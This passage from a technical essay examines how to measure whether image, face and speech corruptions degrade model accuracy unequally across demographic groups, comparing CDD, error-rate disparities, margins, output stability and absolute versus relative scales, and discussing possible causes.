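A degradation version of equalised odds requires that the TPR and FPR disparities both be zero. A degradation version of demographic parity requires the same of the positive-rate disparity. Dai and colleagues do not test either one, and leave other fairness criteria to future work. For the three cases, in percentage points:

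| Case | CDD (accuracy) | TPR disparity | FPR disparity | Positive-rate disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal base rates | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Opposite errors | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Harm to one group | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The changes need to keep their signs here. With opposite errors, the share marked ill falls by 10 points in group A and rises by 10 points in group B. Taking the absolute value of each change before comparing the groups, as the published definition of CDD does, would give a positive-rate disparity of zero.

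Unlike the positive-rate disparity, the TPR and FPR disparities don't depend on base rates, so they transfer more easily from one hospital to another. Asiaee and Aryan show that a group's rate of positive predictions rises linearly with its base rate, with a slope of TPR minus FPR. They also prove that a useful classifier that satisfies demographic parity under one set of base rates will generally violate it under another. However, when error rates are measured separately, each one is calculated from fewer people. The TPR for men in the CelebA hair-colour test, for example, depends on only 180 photographs.

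An audit that includes these measures is still incomplete. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between two groups' data as a vector, and each fairness criterion as a direction along which an evaluator measures that vector. A finite list of criteria covers only some directions. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on the list and still violate one that isn't on it.

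CDD fits this description if the signs of the drops are kept. It compares the two groups' average scores, where a person scores 1 if the model classifies them correctly only on the clean image, −1 if it does so only on the corrupted image, and 0 otherwise. Adding CDD to a list of criteria therefore covers one more direction. However, the violated criterion that Matsui Smola and Smola construct need not correspond to any harm, which makes the theorem less discouraging. An evaluator can start from the harms that matter in a given use and choose the error rates that would reveal them.

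### Missed diagnoses and false matches

In medicine, the most serious harm is often a missed diagnosis, which can delay or prevent treatment. If "positive" means ill, the TPR disparity shows whether corruption makes missed diagnoses more common in one group. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) measures missed diagnoses as the false positive rate for the label "No Finding", so the same harm would appear in the FPR disparity. On the original CheXpert images, the rate of missed diagnoses differed by 12.3 points between the best and worst subgroups, and on MIMIC, another collection of chest X-rays, it differed by 61.4 points. A study of corruption would need to subtract such gaps before attributing a disparity to image quality.

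In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring a degradation version of equalised odds. They added simulated noise to X-rays and MRI scans, restored the images with three kinds of AI reconstruction model, and gave the restored images to diagnostic models trained on the originals. For the CheXpert X-rays, they paired 12 medical findings with each reconstruction model, making 36 combinations.

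Overall performance barely changed when measured by AUROC, which shows how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. The CheXpert average moved by about 1%. But the equalised-odds gap between the sexes grew significantly in 8 of the 36 combinations and shrank significantly in none. Between age groups, it grew in 4 and shrank in 8. Some of the changes were around 5 points. AUROC does not depend on the threshold at which a model classifies a patient as ill, which may partly explain why it barely changed when the gaps did.

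Wohlrapp and colleagues consider these effects modest compared with the gaps the diagnostic models already had. Across all their tasks, the median increase in the gap between the sexes was 24%, but the original gap averaged only about 5 points. They also compare only the size of the gap before and after, so they would record no change if a 5-point gap in favour of men became a 5-point gap in favour of women, whereas a TPR or FPR disparity would be 10 points.

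In a police search, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion, while a missed match leaves a suspect unidentified. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications through face recognition, and six involved Black people who were wrongfully accused (cited in Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025, *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*).

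Cuellar and colleagues tested an open-source face recognition model on computer-generated faces, searching for each one in a database of 167. As image quality worsened, especially through blur and low resolution, the model missed more true matches, and the differences between race and gender groups grew. False matches mostly became rarer and the differences between groups shrank, although low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false matches. A single accuracy figure would mix these two trends and probably hide the one in false matches, since the highest rate of missed matches was about 20 times the highest rate of false ones. The FPR disparity would also need to keep its sign, because false matches fell most in the groups that had the most of them, and an unsigned disparity would make this look like growing inequality.

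Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, found the opposite trend for false matches, which rose sharply beyond a certain level of blur or loss of resolution. Under these conditions, the difference between men and women was much larger than the difference between African-American and Caucasian people.

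The two studies used different decision rules. Cuellar and colleagues' system returned every face above a fixed similarity threshold, so it often returned nobody when blur lowered the scores. Bhatta and colleagues studied searches that return the most similar face, however weak the resemblance. If blur makes a stranger's photograph score higher than the right person's, the search returns the stranger. Every missed match for someone in the database is therefore also a false match, and the TPR disparity captures both. A search for someone who is not in the database always returns a false match, even with a perfect image, so degradation cannot raise the error rate and every degradation measure is zero.

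## Other ways to measure unequal robustness

To compute CDD, an evaluator must choose a corruption and a severity, know the true label of every test image, and measure each group's loss of accuracy in percentage points. Other measures of unequal robustness drop one or more of these requirements. Their results can differ from CDD's on which group a model serves worse, sometimes even when they are computed from the same four accuracies.

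### Distance from the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates images that it labels differently. An image's margin, d(x), is its distance to this boundary, or the size of the smallest change to the image that would change its predicted label. Nanda and colleagues say a model has robustness bias when one group's images lie significantly closer to the boundary, or farther from it, than everyone else's.

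They measure this by choosing a distance τ and counting the people in group G whom the model classifies correctly and whose margin is larger than τ:

I(G, τ) = (members of G with ŷ = y and d(x) > τ) ÷ (all members of G)

At τ = 0 this is the group's ordinary accuracy. As τ increases the figure falls towards zero, and it falls faster for a group that lies near the boundary. To compare groups, Nanda and colleagues count only the people whom the model classifies correctly:

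RB(G, τ) = |P(d(x) > τ | x in G, ŷ = y) − P(d(x) > τ | x not in G, ŷ = y)|

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 people correctly in one group and 60 of 100 in another, and that 45 of the 90 and 30 of the 60 have margins larger than τ. The first formula gives 45% and 30%, a difference of 15 percentage points. The second gives a difference of zero, because half of the correctly classified people in each group have margins larger than τ.

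Since any single τ is arbitrary, Nanda and colleagues also use the area under the whole curve of I(G, τ). With two groups, A and B, their summary is:

σ(A) = [area(A) − area(B)] ÷ area(B)

A positive value means that group A is more robust. The area equals the group's accuracy multiplied by the average margin of its correctly classified members, so σ depends on both accuracy and margins. If the margins are distributed identically in both groups but accuracy is 90% in group A and 60% in group B, σ(A) is 0.5. Group A then appears 50% more robust, although RB is zero at every distance.

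Margins can reveal a weakness before it lowers accuracy. If a light blur causes no errors in either group, the CDD is zero, but one group may still be much closer to the point where errors begin. Margins also guarantee a minimum accuracy. A corruption that moves every image by at most τ cannot change the model's answer for an image with a margin larger than τ, so the group's accuracy cannot fall below I(G, τ).

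For ordinary corruptions this guarantee is usually too conservative to be useful, because the margin is the distance in the most damaging direction, while noise moves the image in a random one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to each value moves the image about 2.2 units (0.04 × √3,072). But if the boundary is flat, the image typically moves only about 0.04 units towards or away from it. This noise would almost never change the label of an image with a margin of 0.4, so two groups with margins of 0.4 and 0.8 would show a clear robustness bias but a CDD of zero.

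### Estimating the distance

The decision boundary of a neural network is too irregular for anyone to calculate the nearest point on it, so Nanda and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on the margins.

The upper bound comes from two adversarial attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. If an attack finds an altered image with a different label at a distance of 0.7 from the original, the boundary is at most 0.7 away. It may be closer, because the attack can miss a smaller change that also changes the label.

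The lower bound comes from randomised smoothing, which builds a smoothed classifier by averaging the original network's output over many noisy copies of an image. A calculation then gives a radius around the image within which the smoothed classifier's answer will, with high probability, stay the same. The radius describes the smoothed classifier and not the original network, so Nanda and colleagues advise against putting much weight on comparisons between the two kinds of estimate.

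Even valid bounds on the margin can misidentify which group is more robust. If two groups have equal true margins and an attack overestimates the margin by 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other, the second will look more robust. To see how often this happens, Nanda and colleagues used multinomial logistic regression, whose flat decision boundaries make it possible to calculate the margin exactly. For 151 groups from five image datasets, they checked whether the estimated σ had the same sign as the exact one. The sign shows whether a group is more or less robust than the rest. It matched for 125 groups (83%) with each attack and for 101 (66.9%) with randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing was therefore wrong for a third of the groups, compared with about half for random guessing.

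These rates may not apply to audits of face systems. Of the 151 groups, 130 were non-demographic categories from general image collections, such as kinds of animal or vehicle. The attacks' results on neural networks also can't be checked against an exact answer. On five networks, the two attacks agreed about the direction in 94% of comparisons, but both overestimate margins and could be wrong in the same way.

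### Stability of the output

Output stability is the share of inputs for which a model gives the same answer on the clean and corrupted versions, whether or not the answer is right:

Stability = P(f(c(x)) = f(x))

Another measure is the probability that a model gives the same answer for an image before and after corruption, P(f(c(x)) = f(x)). Accuracy on corrupted images, P(f(c(x)) = y), compares the model's answer with the true label instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure this consistency on short sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens or changes in some other small way. Their flip probability is the share of frames whose predicted label differs from the previous frame's, or from the clean first frame's when the change is random noise.

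Measuring stability requires no true labels, so evaluators can use data that nobody has annotated for the task. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested systems that draw a box around each face in a picture. Their datasets did not record the correct boxes, and they wanted to separate the effect of the noise from the quality of the system. They therefore treated each system's output on the clean image as correct and scored how closely its output on the corrupted image matched. They compared groups using odds, the score divided by one minus the score. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give odds of 9 and 4, and an odds ratio of 2.25.

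The measure's weakness is that a model can score well while being consistently wrong. For example, a gender classifier that labelled every woman as a man, in both clean and blurred photographs, would have perfect stability.

Corruption can make a model wrong about some people it had right and right about others it had wrong. A group's drop in accuracy is the difference between the two, so these changes can cancel out. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted both kinds of change. It tested 13 models that answer questions about images on BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions, with each image corrupted in 19 ways at five severities. The table shows each outcome as a share of all pairs of clean and corrupted images.

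| | Right on the corrupted image | Wrong on the corrupted image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 39.91% | 12.04% |
| Wrong on the clean image | 4.82% | 43.23% |

Accuracy fell by 7.22 points, from 51.95% to 44.73%, but corruption changed whether the answer was right in 16.86% of pairs. The fall in accuracy is smaller because answers that became right offset some of those that became wrong, which can happen on any test set. The models changed their answers in about 24% of pairs, since some moved from one wrong option to another. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers respond to corruption, so these rates of change are higher than they would be on an ordinary test set.

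BENCH-C does not divide people into groups, but a hypothetical example shows how this cancelling could affect CDD. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for each of two groups on clean images and 60% accurate for each on blurred ones. Blur turns correct predictions wrong for 12% of people in the first group and wrong predictions correct for 2%, while in the second group the figures are 30% and 20%. The CDD is zero, yet blur changed whether the model was right for 14% of the first group and 50% of the second. An evaluator who already has the labels can publish both rates for each group without running more tests.

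Sui and colleagues also measure the models' confidence. For each answer, they measure how far the probability the model gives its chosen option is from 1 if the answer is right, or from 0 if it is wrong. Among answers that were right both with and without corruption, this distance grew by an average of 0.019 under corruption, so the models gave the right option slightly less probability. Comparing this figure between groups could show that the models are becoming less confident in their right answers for one group before their accuracy for that group falls.

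### Adjusting for difficulty

The relative corruption error of Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusts for difficulty by dividing the errors that a corruption adds to a model by the errors it adds to AlexNet:

Relative CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c) − 5 × E(clean)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

The numerator sums the model's drop in accuracy over the five severities. Subtracting the clean error can change the conclusion. ResNet-50's mean corruption error was well below AlexNet's, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement between the two families of network on the relative measure. The newer models did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on clean ones.

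An evaluator who adapts the formula to groups of people must choose a divisor. Dividing both groups' drops by AlexNet's drop on the whole test set rescales them equally, so the comparison between the groups stays the same. Dividing each group's drop by AlexNet's drop on that same group instead measures whether the model's drops are more unequal than AlexNet's. If both models lose 5 points on one group and 10 on the other, each group scores 1, so the scores show no disparity even though the second group's drop is twice as large.

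Speech recognition has its own version of a drop. The word error rate (WER) is the number of words that an editor would have to replace, delete or insert to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, define word error rate degradation as:

WERD = WER(corrupted speech) − WER(clean speech)

WERD can exceed 100 points, unlike a drop in accuracy, because a model can insert any number of words that nobody said. One model's error rate rose by 205 points on accented Spanish.

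When they average over many kinds of corruption, Shah and colleagues divide by an estimate of how much each one harmed the sound:

Normalised WERD = WERD ÷ estimated loss of speech quality

The estimates come from DNSMOS and PESQ, two programs that predict how highly people would rate a recording. At the mildest level, the estimated quality loss is 52.4 for Gaussian noise and 22.3 for background conversation. The same rise in errors therefore counts more than twice as much when background conversation causes it. This weighting makes sense if perceived quality is a good guide to difficulty, but a recording can sound pleasant and still be hard to transcribe. Comparing groups also requires the quality estimates to be equally reliable for both groups' voices.

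The clean baseline also varies. For noise and echo, Shah and colleagues compare each recording with its own clean version. Recordings of accented speakers and dinner parties have no clean version, so they use a collection of audiobooks as the baseline. WERD then includes the effects of vocabulary and speaking style as well as the accent or the room.

To compare women and men, Shah and colleagues take the logarithm of the women's WER divided by the men's. A positive value means more errors for women. Like the accuracy gap on corrupted images, this ratio includes any difference that existed on clean speech. An evaluator can remove that part by subtracting the clean log ratio, which leaves:

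log[WER(women, corrupted) ÷ WER(women, clean)] − log[WER(men, corrupted) ÷ WER(men, clean)]

Suppose noise raises women's error rate from 4% to 8% and men's from 5% to 10%. Both rates double, so this expression is zero, even though men's error rate rises by 5 percentage points and women's by 4.

### Curves across severities

A CDD computed at severity 3 gives no information about severity 2 or 4. Joshi, Suau and colleagues (2021), in *Fair SA*, instead plot the difference between a group and everyone else at many levels of a corruption:

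Gap(level) = success rate(group, level) − success rate(everyone else, level)

They do this for two face recognition tasks. In self-matching, the system must match a corrupted photograph to the original, so the task tests output stability. Every uncorrupted picture matches itself, so the curve starts at zero. Each later point is the signed difference between the two drops in match rate.

In verification, the system matches a corrupted photograph with other pictures of the same person. Success is the share of true matches it accepts when the threshold lets through 1% of false ones. Success rates can differ between groups even without corruption, so Joshi and colleagues first remove pairs of uncorrupted images that the system wrongly matches. They acknowledge that this can remove more people from some groups than from others.

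They summarise each curve by the area between it and zero, counting any part below zero as negative. A model's overall score is the sum of the absolute values of these areas over all groups and corruptions. A low score can hide large gaps, because the area is zero if a model favours a group at mild levels and disfavours it by as much at strong ones. Averaging over levels can also obscure the extremes. For example, VGGFace2 had the best overall score in self-matching but was the least fair model for some groups at the strongest corruption.

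A narrowing gap between groups can also mislead. As motion blur increased, the performance gap between younger and older people in a model called FaceNet first widened and then narrowed. Joshi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a collapse in the model's performance, and conclude that evaluators should examine fairness and robustness together.

When a model is more accurate for one group on clean images, CDD can be large even if corruption reduces both groups to the same accuracy. Suppose a model that chooses between two answers is 95% accurate for one group and 70% for the other, and heavy blur reduces it to guessing, at 50% for both. The accuracy gap on blurred images is zero, but the CDD is 25 points, the same as the original gap, because accuracy fell by 45 points for the first group and 20 for the second.

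### How the scale can reverse the verdict

Differences in starting accuracy also matter in less extreme cases. Suppose corruption reduces accuracy from 95% to 85% for group A and from 70% to 62% for group B. Which group it harms more depends on how the evaluator expresses the loss.

| Scale | Group A | Group B | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy lost | 10 | 8 | A |
| Share of clean accuracy lost | 10.5% | 11.4% | B |
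| Error rate on corrupted images ÷ error rate on clean ones | 3.00 | 1.27 | A |
| Odds of a right answer on clean images ÷ odds on corrupted ones | 3.35 | 1.43 | A |
| Share of accuracy above chance lost, if chance is 50% | 22% | 40% | B |

Group A loses more points than Group B, but it starts from a higher level, so its loss is a smaller share of its original accuracy. Because Group A's error rate starts at only 5%, an extra 10 points triples it. Group B's error rate rises from 30% to 38%, an increase of only 27%.

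Published results contain similar reversals. Among the models that Sui and colleagues tested, SAIL-VL lost slightly more accuracy than Gemma3 (6.3 points against 6.1) but kept a larger share of its original accuracy (89.2% against 85.8%). In Dai and colleagues' FairFace test, noise lowered accuracy by 20.08 points for the disadvantaged group and 17.04 points for the advantaged group. But guessing a person's gender is right about half the time, and the advantaged group lost a larger share of its accuracy above that level (about 71% against about 61%).

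### Absolute and relative inequality in health

Health researchers have long debated the same choice between absolute measures of inequality, which subtract one group's rate from another's, and relative measures, which divide one rate by the other. *When the technical is also normative* explains that an absolute measure stays the same if everyone's health improves by an equal amount, and a relative measure stays the same if it improves by an equal percentage.

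CDD compares absolute drops in accuracy, but in some situations it is more natural to call the harm equal when both groups lose the same percentage of their clean accuracy. Suppose blur makes one in ten photographs unreadable in each group, the model always gets those wrong, and nothing else changes. Accuracy falls from 95% to 85.5% in one group and from 70% to 63% in the other. The CDD is 2.5 points, even though blur ruined the same share of each group's photographs and both groups lost 10% of their clean accuracy.

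Relative measures can also make very different situations look alike. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* (Kirkby, Antiporta and colleagues, 2024) compared urban and rural areas in 92 countries. The ratio of the urban to the rural share of children who had received no dose of a basic vaccine was similar in Egypt and Angola, but the difference between the two shares was half a percentage point in Egypt and 32.1 points in Angola.

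With yes-or-no outcomes, relative inequality also depends on whether the researcher counts successes or failures. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* warns regulators to be consistent about this when they compare policies. Across the countries that Kirkby and colleagues studied, the urban rate of children with all three doses was typically 1.03 times the rural rate, which suggests near equality. For children with no dose, the ratio was 0.76, a sizeable urban advantage. The same happens with accuracy and error, which is why the second and third rows of the table above disagree. Differences in points avoid the problem, and so do odds ratios, which simply become their reciprocals when the researcher counts errors instead of correct answers.

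### Choosing a scale

Percentage points suit an evaluator who wants to know how many people a corruption affects. With 1,000 people in each group, the corruption in the table adds 100 errors in group A and 80 in group B. Public health researchers use absolute measures for similar reasons. *The impact of alcohol taxation increase on all-cause mortality inequalities in Lithuania* notes that a 1.8-fold difference in death rates from a rare cause may matter less than a 1.2-fold difference from a common one.

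The share of clean accuracy lost is better for judging how fragile a model's correct answers are. If corruption never turns a wrong answer into a right one, this share is the probability that someone classified correctly on a clean image will be misclassified on the corrupted one. Accuracy above chance helps decide whether the output is still worth using, especially for a group whose accuracy was already low on clean images.

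The error ratio suits systems that rely on people to deal with failures. Suppose an airport has separate staff for each group to help travellers whom its face scanners reject. Bad light will triple the work of the staff serving group A and add about a quarter to the work of those serving group B. But the ratio becomes unstable when errors on clean inputs are very rare.

No scale is correct for every purpose. *Health Disparity Measures*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, finds no gold standard and recommends using both absolute and relative measures. *Writing about health inequality* (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025) adds that reports should give the overall level of the outcome and each group's share of the population. Readers who have all four accuracies can calculate every row of the table.

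Evaluators should also choose their main scale before they see the results. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* warns that researchers can easily present whichever measure best supports the conclusion they want. In the table, group A lost more points but group B lost a larger share of its accuracy, so a developer accused of neglecting group B could cite the first fact and a critic could cite the second.

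## Why the same corruption can cost one group more accuracy

Suppose an evaluator adds equally strong noise to every photograph, and accuracy falls by 6 percentage points for one group and 16 for the other. Several mechanisms could produce this difference. Some follow mathematically from stated assumptions, researchers have measured others in real networks, and a few are conjecture. Dai and colleagues measured disparities but did not test their causes, so any explanation of their results is an inference.

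### Unequal margins

For a classifier that chooses between two labels, count an image's margin as positive if the model classifies the image correctly and negative if it does not. A group's accuracy is then the share of its images with positive margins. Suppose the margins in a group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Noise moves each image a random distance towards or away from the decision boundary, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Because the variances add:

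Accuracy = Φ(μ ÷ √(σ² + s²))

Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Suppose group A's margins on clean images have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and group B's have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Then μ ÷ σ is 2 for both groups, so both have an accuracy of Φ(2) = 97.7%.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | CDD (points) |
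|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 92.1% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 92.1% | 81.4% | 10.7 |
| 2 | 81.4% | 68.6% | 12.8 |
| 5 | 65.3% | 57.9% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 57.9% | 54.0% | 3.9 |

Group B's margins are half the size of group A's, so any noise affects group B as much as noise twice as strong would affect group A. As the noise gets stronger, the disparity grows at first, then shrinks as both groups approach 50%, the accuracy of guessing. A small CDD at high severity may therefore mean only that the model is close to guessing for everyone. When the clean accuracies differ, the CDD approaches the clean gap rather than zero, as in the earlier example of heavy blur.

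An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse to allow for this saturation. Each accuracy corresponds to a value of t, and if r is a group's clean value divided by its noisy value, then s ÷ σ = √(r² − 1). This is the ratio of the noise to the spread of the group's margins. For noise of standard deviation 1, it is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. In the untreated FairFace model, it is about 3.5 for the advantaged group and 2.7 for the disadvantaged group. By this measure, noise affected the advantaged group more, although that group lost 3 fewer points of accuracy. The calculation depends on the assumption that margins are normally distributed.

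The table follows mathematically from that assumption and doesn't show whether real groups have different margins. Nanda and colleagues estimated robustness bias and found less robust subgroups in almost all cases, including some defined by race or gender. In their example from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, changing an image by 0.5 units could alter the age group that a network predicted for a Black woman, but a change of the same size did not alter the prediction for a white man. They attribute unequal margins both to the data and to the complicated boundaries that neural networks learn.

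*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found that margins also differ between the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, even in networks trained to resist attacks. In some of these networks, the difference between the two highest output scores closely tracked the margin, so an evaluator could detect unequal margins without running an attack on every image. In others it did not, so an evaluator can rely on this shortcut only after checking that the score difference tracks the margin for each group.

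Unequal margins may explain published CDDs, but this is still conjecture. These studies measure the distance to the boundary in the most damaging direction, whereas s in the formula is only the part of an ordinary corruption that points towards the boundary. Snow could move one group's images mostly along the boundary and another's mostly towards it, so the group with smaller margins would not necessarily lose more accuracy.

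### Equal noise and different populations

Equally strong noise can also lead to unequal errors when a model learns from noisy data. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved this for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a category. In their setting, a person's true features z determine the outcome y exactly, by the same rule for everyone, y = βz + α. The model sees only x = z + u, where u is random noise with mean zero and the same strength in both groups. It has unlimited data, so neither group has too few examples.

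The disparity arises because noise flattens the line that fits the data best. When part of the variation in x is noise, an unusually high x is probably partly luck, so the best prediction lies closer to the population average. With one feature, let Λ be the noise's share of the variance of x:

Λ = Var(u) ÷ [Var(z) + Var(u)]

Fitted slope = (1 − Λ)β

Fitted intercept = α + Λβ × (mean of z)

The model therefore tends to be wrong in a consistent direction about any group whose average differs from the population's. Khani and Liang measure this with the residual, the true value minus the predicted one. Their Proposition 1 gives the differences between groups 0 and 1 when the model does not know who belongs to which group. For one feature it reduces to:

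Difference in mean residual = |Λβ × Δμ|

Difference in mean squared error = |(Λβ)² × Δσ² − (p₁ − p₀) × (Λβ × Δμ)²|

Here Δμ and Δσ² are the differences between the groups in the mean and variance of z, and p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. Unequal means are enough to make the model overestimate one group and underestimate the other. For squared error, the groups' sizes and variances matter too.

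In Khani and Liang's worked example, y equals z and the noise has variance 1. One group has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the other has mean 4 and variance 1. Khani and Liang write in one sentence that the group with mean 4 is twice as large as the other, but their published results fit only if the group with mean 1 is twice as large. In that case the population has mean 2 and variance 8/3, so Λ is 3/11, the slope is 8/11 and the intercept is 6/11.

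| | Larger group (mean 1) | Smaller group (mean 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 1.27 | 3.45 |
| Mean residual | −0.27 | +0.55 |
| Mean squared error | 0.64 | 0.90 |

If the model is also given each person's group, it can fit a separate intercept for each group. The mean residuals become zero, and the mean squared errors fall to 0.34 and 0.52. But two people with identical true features now get predictions that differ by 1.8 if they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang prove in general that using group membership removes the consistent over- and underestimation of groups but treats similar individuals differently.

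They also added noise to three real datasets, where their assumptions hold only roughly. When they predicted crime rates in US communities, whose features differ widely by race, the gap in squared error grew with more noise. When they predicted law students' grades, the gap between racial groups grew unless the model knew each student's race. The gap between the sexes, whose data had similar means and variances, did not grow.

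Khani and Liang fit their model to noisy features, whereas CDD concerns a model trained on clean data. In the worked example, training on clean data removes the disparity. The model would learn that y equals z, and on noisy data its mean residual would be zero and its mean squared error would be 1 for both groups. This error is larger than either group's error under the model trained on noisy data.

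The theorem is therefore more relevant to developers who add noise to their training images to make a network more robust, or whose supposedly clean images are already noisy. Differences between populations can still matter for a classifier trained on clean data, because noise mainly changes the answers for people near the decision boundary. If one group has more people there, more of its answers will change.

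### Class composition

Corruption can also make a network give one answer more often, which lowers accuracy more for a group for whom that answer is usually wrong. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on inputs increasingly different from their training data, including noisy and rotated images. Across eight datasets, the predictions tended to move towards a single constant output, which was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data.

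Kang and colleagues measured weaker signals in the later layers of the network when inputs were unfamiliar, which suggests why this happens. With a weaker signal, the output depended more on the biases, which are constants the network adds at each layer whatever the input. When they set the signal to zero near the end of the network, the remaining constants produced roughly the label frequencies. They also proved results that support this explanation, but only for a simplified type of network. They found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, and do not yet know exactly when the pattern holds.

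*Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that if a network can output any number, its predictions can grow without limit as inputs become less familiar, whereas a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1. It considers predictions that drift towards a constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible answer than an absurd one.

Corruption can push a model's answers towards a label that was not the most common one in training. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded how four networks classified them. The dataset has equal numbers of pictures in each category, but severe noise often raised the share of "frog" answers and blur often raised the share of "cat". Changing the brightness had little effect on the mix of answers. In Adult,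 a dataset of census records, missing values often pushed predictions towards the majority class, but multiplying numbers by the wrong factor could push them the other way.

Models pretrained on web data can lose information when images are corrupted too. *Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) tested a CLIP model on ImageNet-C and found that its internal representations retained less information about corrupted images than about clean ones. The model's accuracy fell from 67% on clean images to between 6% and 8% on the three types of noise. Losing information could make a model more likely to give a default answer, but these results alone don't show that this model did so.

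To see how a default answer could affect two groups, suppose that corruption makes a model give the same answer to a random share λ of each group's images and does not affect the rest. Then:

Drop = λ × (clean accuracy − share of the group for whom the default answer is right)

If the model is 95% accurate for both groups on clean images, and the default is right for 90% of one group and 60% of the other, then at a λ of 0.5 accuracy falls by 2.5 points for the first group and 17.5 points for the second. The CDD is 15 points, although corruption affects the same share of images in each group.

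Noise seemed to push the FairReg network towards answering "not blond" in the CelebA hair-colour test, and the same shift may also explain the untreated network's result. The accuracy of Dai and colleagues' untreated network fell from 93.18% to 82.35% for women and from 97.69% to 97.63% for men. By the counts in *ExMap*, 85% of the training photographs show people who are not blond, which makes "not blond" the likely default. That answer is right for nearly all the men in the test set but only 79.8% of the women. A λ of 0.81 reproduces the women's drop and predicts a drop of about 0.02 points for men, compared with the published 0.06.

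The close match for men is weaker evidence than it looks, because any value of λ predicts almost no change for them. The women's photographs might instead have smaller margins. Counting the "blond" answers before and after adding noise would help decide between the two explanations. If the network is defaulting to "not blond", it should label far fewer women blond and make few new mistakes about women who are not blond. If small margins are the cause, it should make new mistakes about both blond and non-blond women.

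### Signal in the input

Some photographs contain less information even before noise is added. The brightness of skin in a photograph depends on how much light reaches the skin and how much it reflects. The differences in brightness that reveal the shape of a face can therefore be smaller in dim light or on darker skin.

Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the two sides of a nose are 0.50 and 0.40 in one photograph and 0.20 and 0.16 in another. The difference is 0.10 in the first and 0.04 in the second. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 is then added to every pixel. If a network compared one pixel from each side, the darker side would look brighter about 4% of the time in the first photograph and 24% of the time in the second.

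A network can reduce this problem by combining many pixels. If it averaged 25 pixels from each side, the noise would reverse the comparison only about 0.02% of the time, even in the darker photograph. Low contrast should therefore matter most for tasks that depend on fine detail. It should also matter less under shot noise than under Gaussian noise, because shot noise is weaker in darker areas. Its standard deviation grows with the square root of the brightness. In the example, the ratio of the brightness difference to the noise is 60% smaller in the darker photograph under Gaussian noise, but only 37% smaller under shot noise.

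This arithmetic shows that low contrast could cause a disparity, but not that it explains one in a real system. Dooley and colleagues found that face detectors were generally more susceptible to corruption on darker-skinned and dimly lit people. They suggest brightness as a possible reason but did not study causes. The simplest version of the low-contrast explanation does not fit their finding that the difference between skin types fell to zero in dim images, where low contrast should have been at its worst.

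An evaluator could test the explanation by adjusting the clean photographs so that both groups have the same average contrast, and then adding the noise. If the CDD disappeared, contrast would be the likely cause; otherwise, the evaluator would have to look for another cause, such as the training data.

### Training data and pretraining

A network trained on fewer examples of a group may learn less reliable ways of recognising its members. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves a related result for small networks trained with DP-SGD, a method that adds noise during training to protect the privacy of the people in the data. It derives an upper limit on each group's test loss, a measure of error, that depends on the strength of the group's features relative to the noise and on the group's share of the data. However, the actual losses could be equal even where the limits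 differ, and the result covers noise added during training rather than noise in test photographs.

Unequal group sizes cannot fully explain the disparity. On FairFace, which has roughly as many people in each group, the untreated network still had a CDD of 3.04 points. Dai and colleagues conclude that imbalance is not the only cause of disparities under corruption and that these disparities reflect "algorithmic biases". Their result supports the first conclusion but not the second, because groups of equal size can still differ in their margins, labels or photographic contrast.

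There is better evidence that the training method matters. On the CelebA hair-colour task, the untreated network lost accuracy almost only for women, while a network trained with GroupDRO lost 2.44 points for women and 4.41 for men. The photographs and the noise settings were the same, so something about the training must have changed which group lost more.

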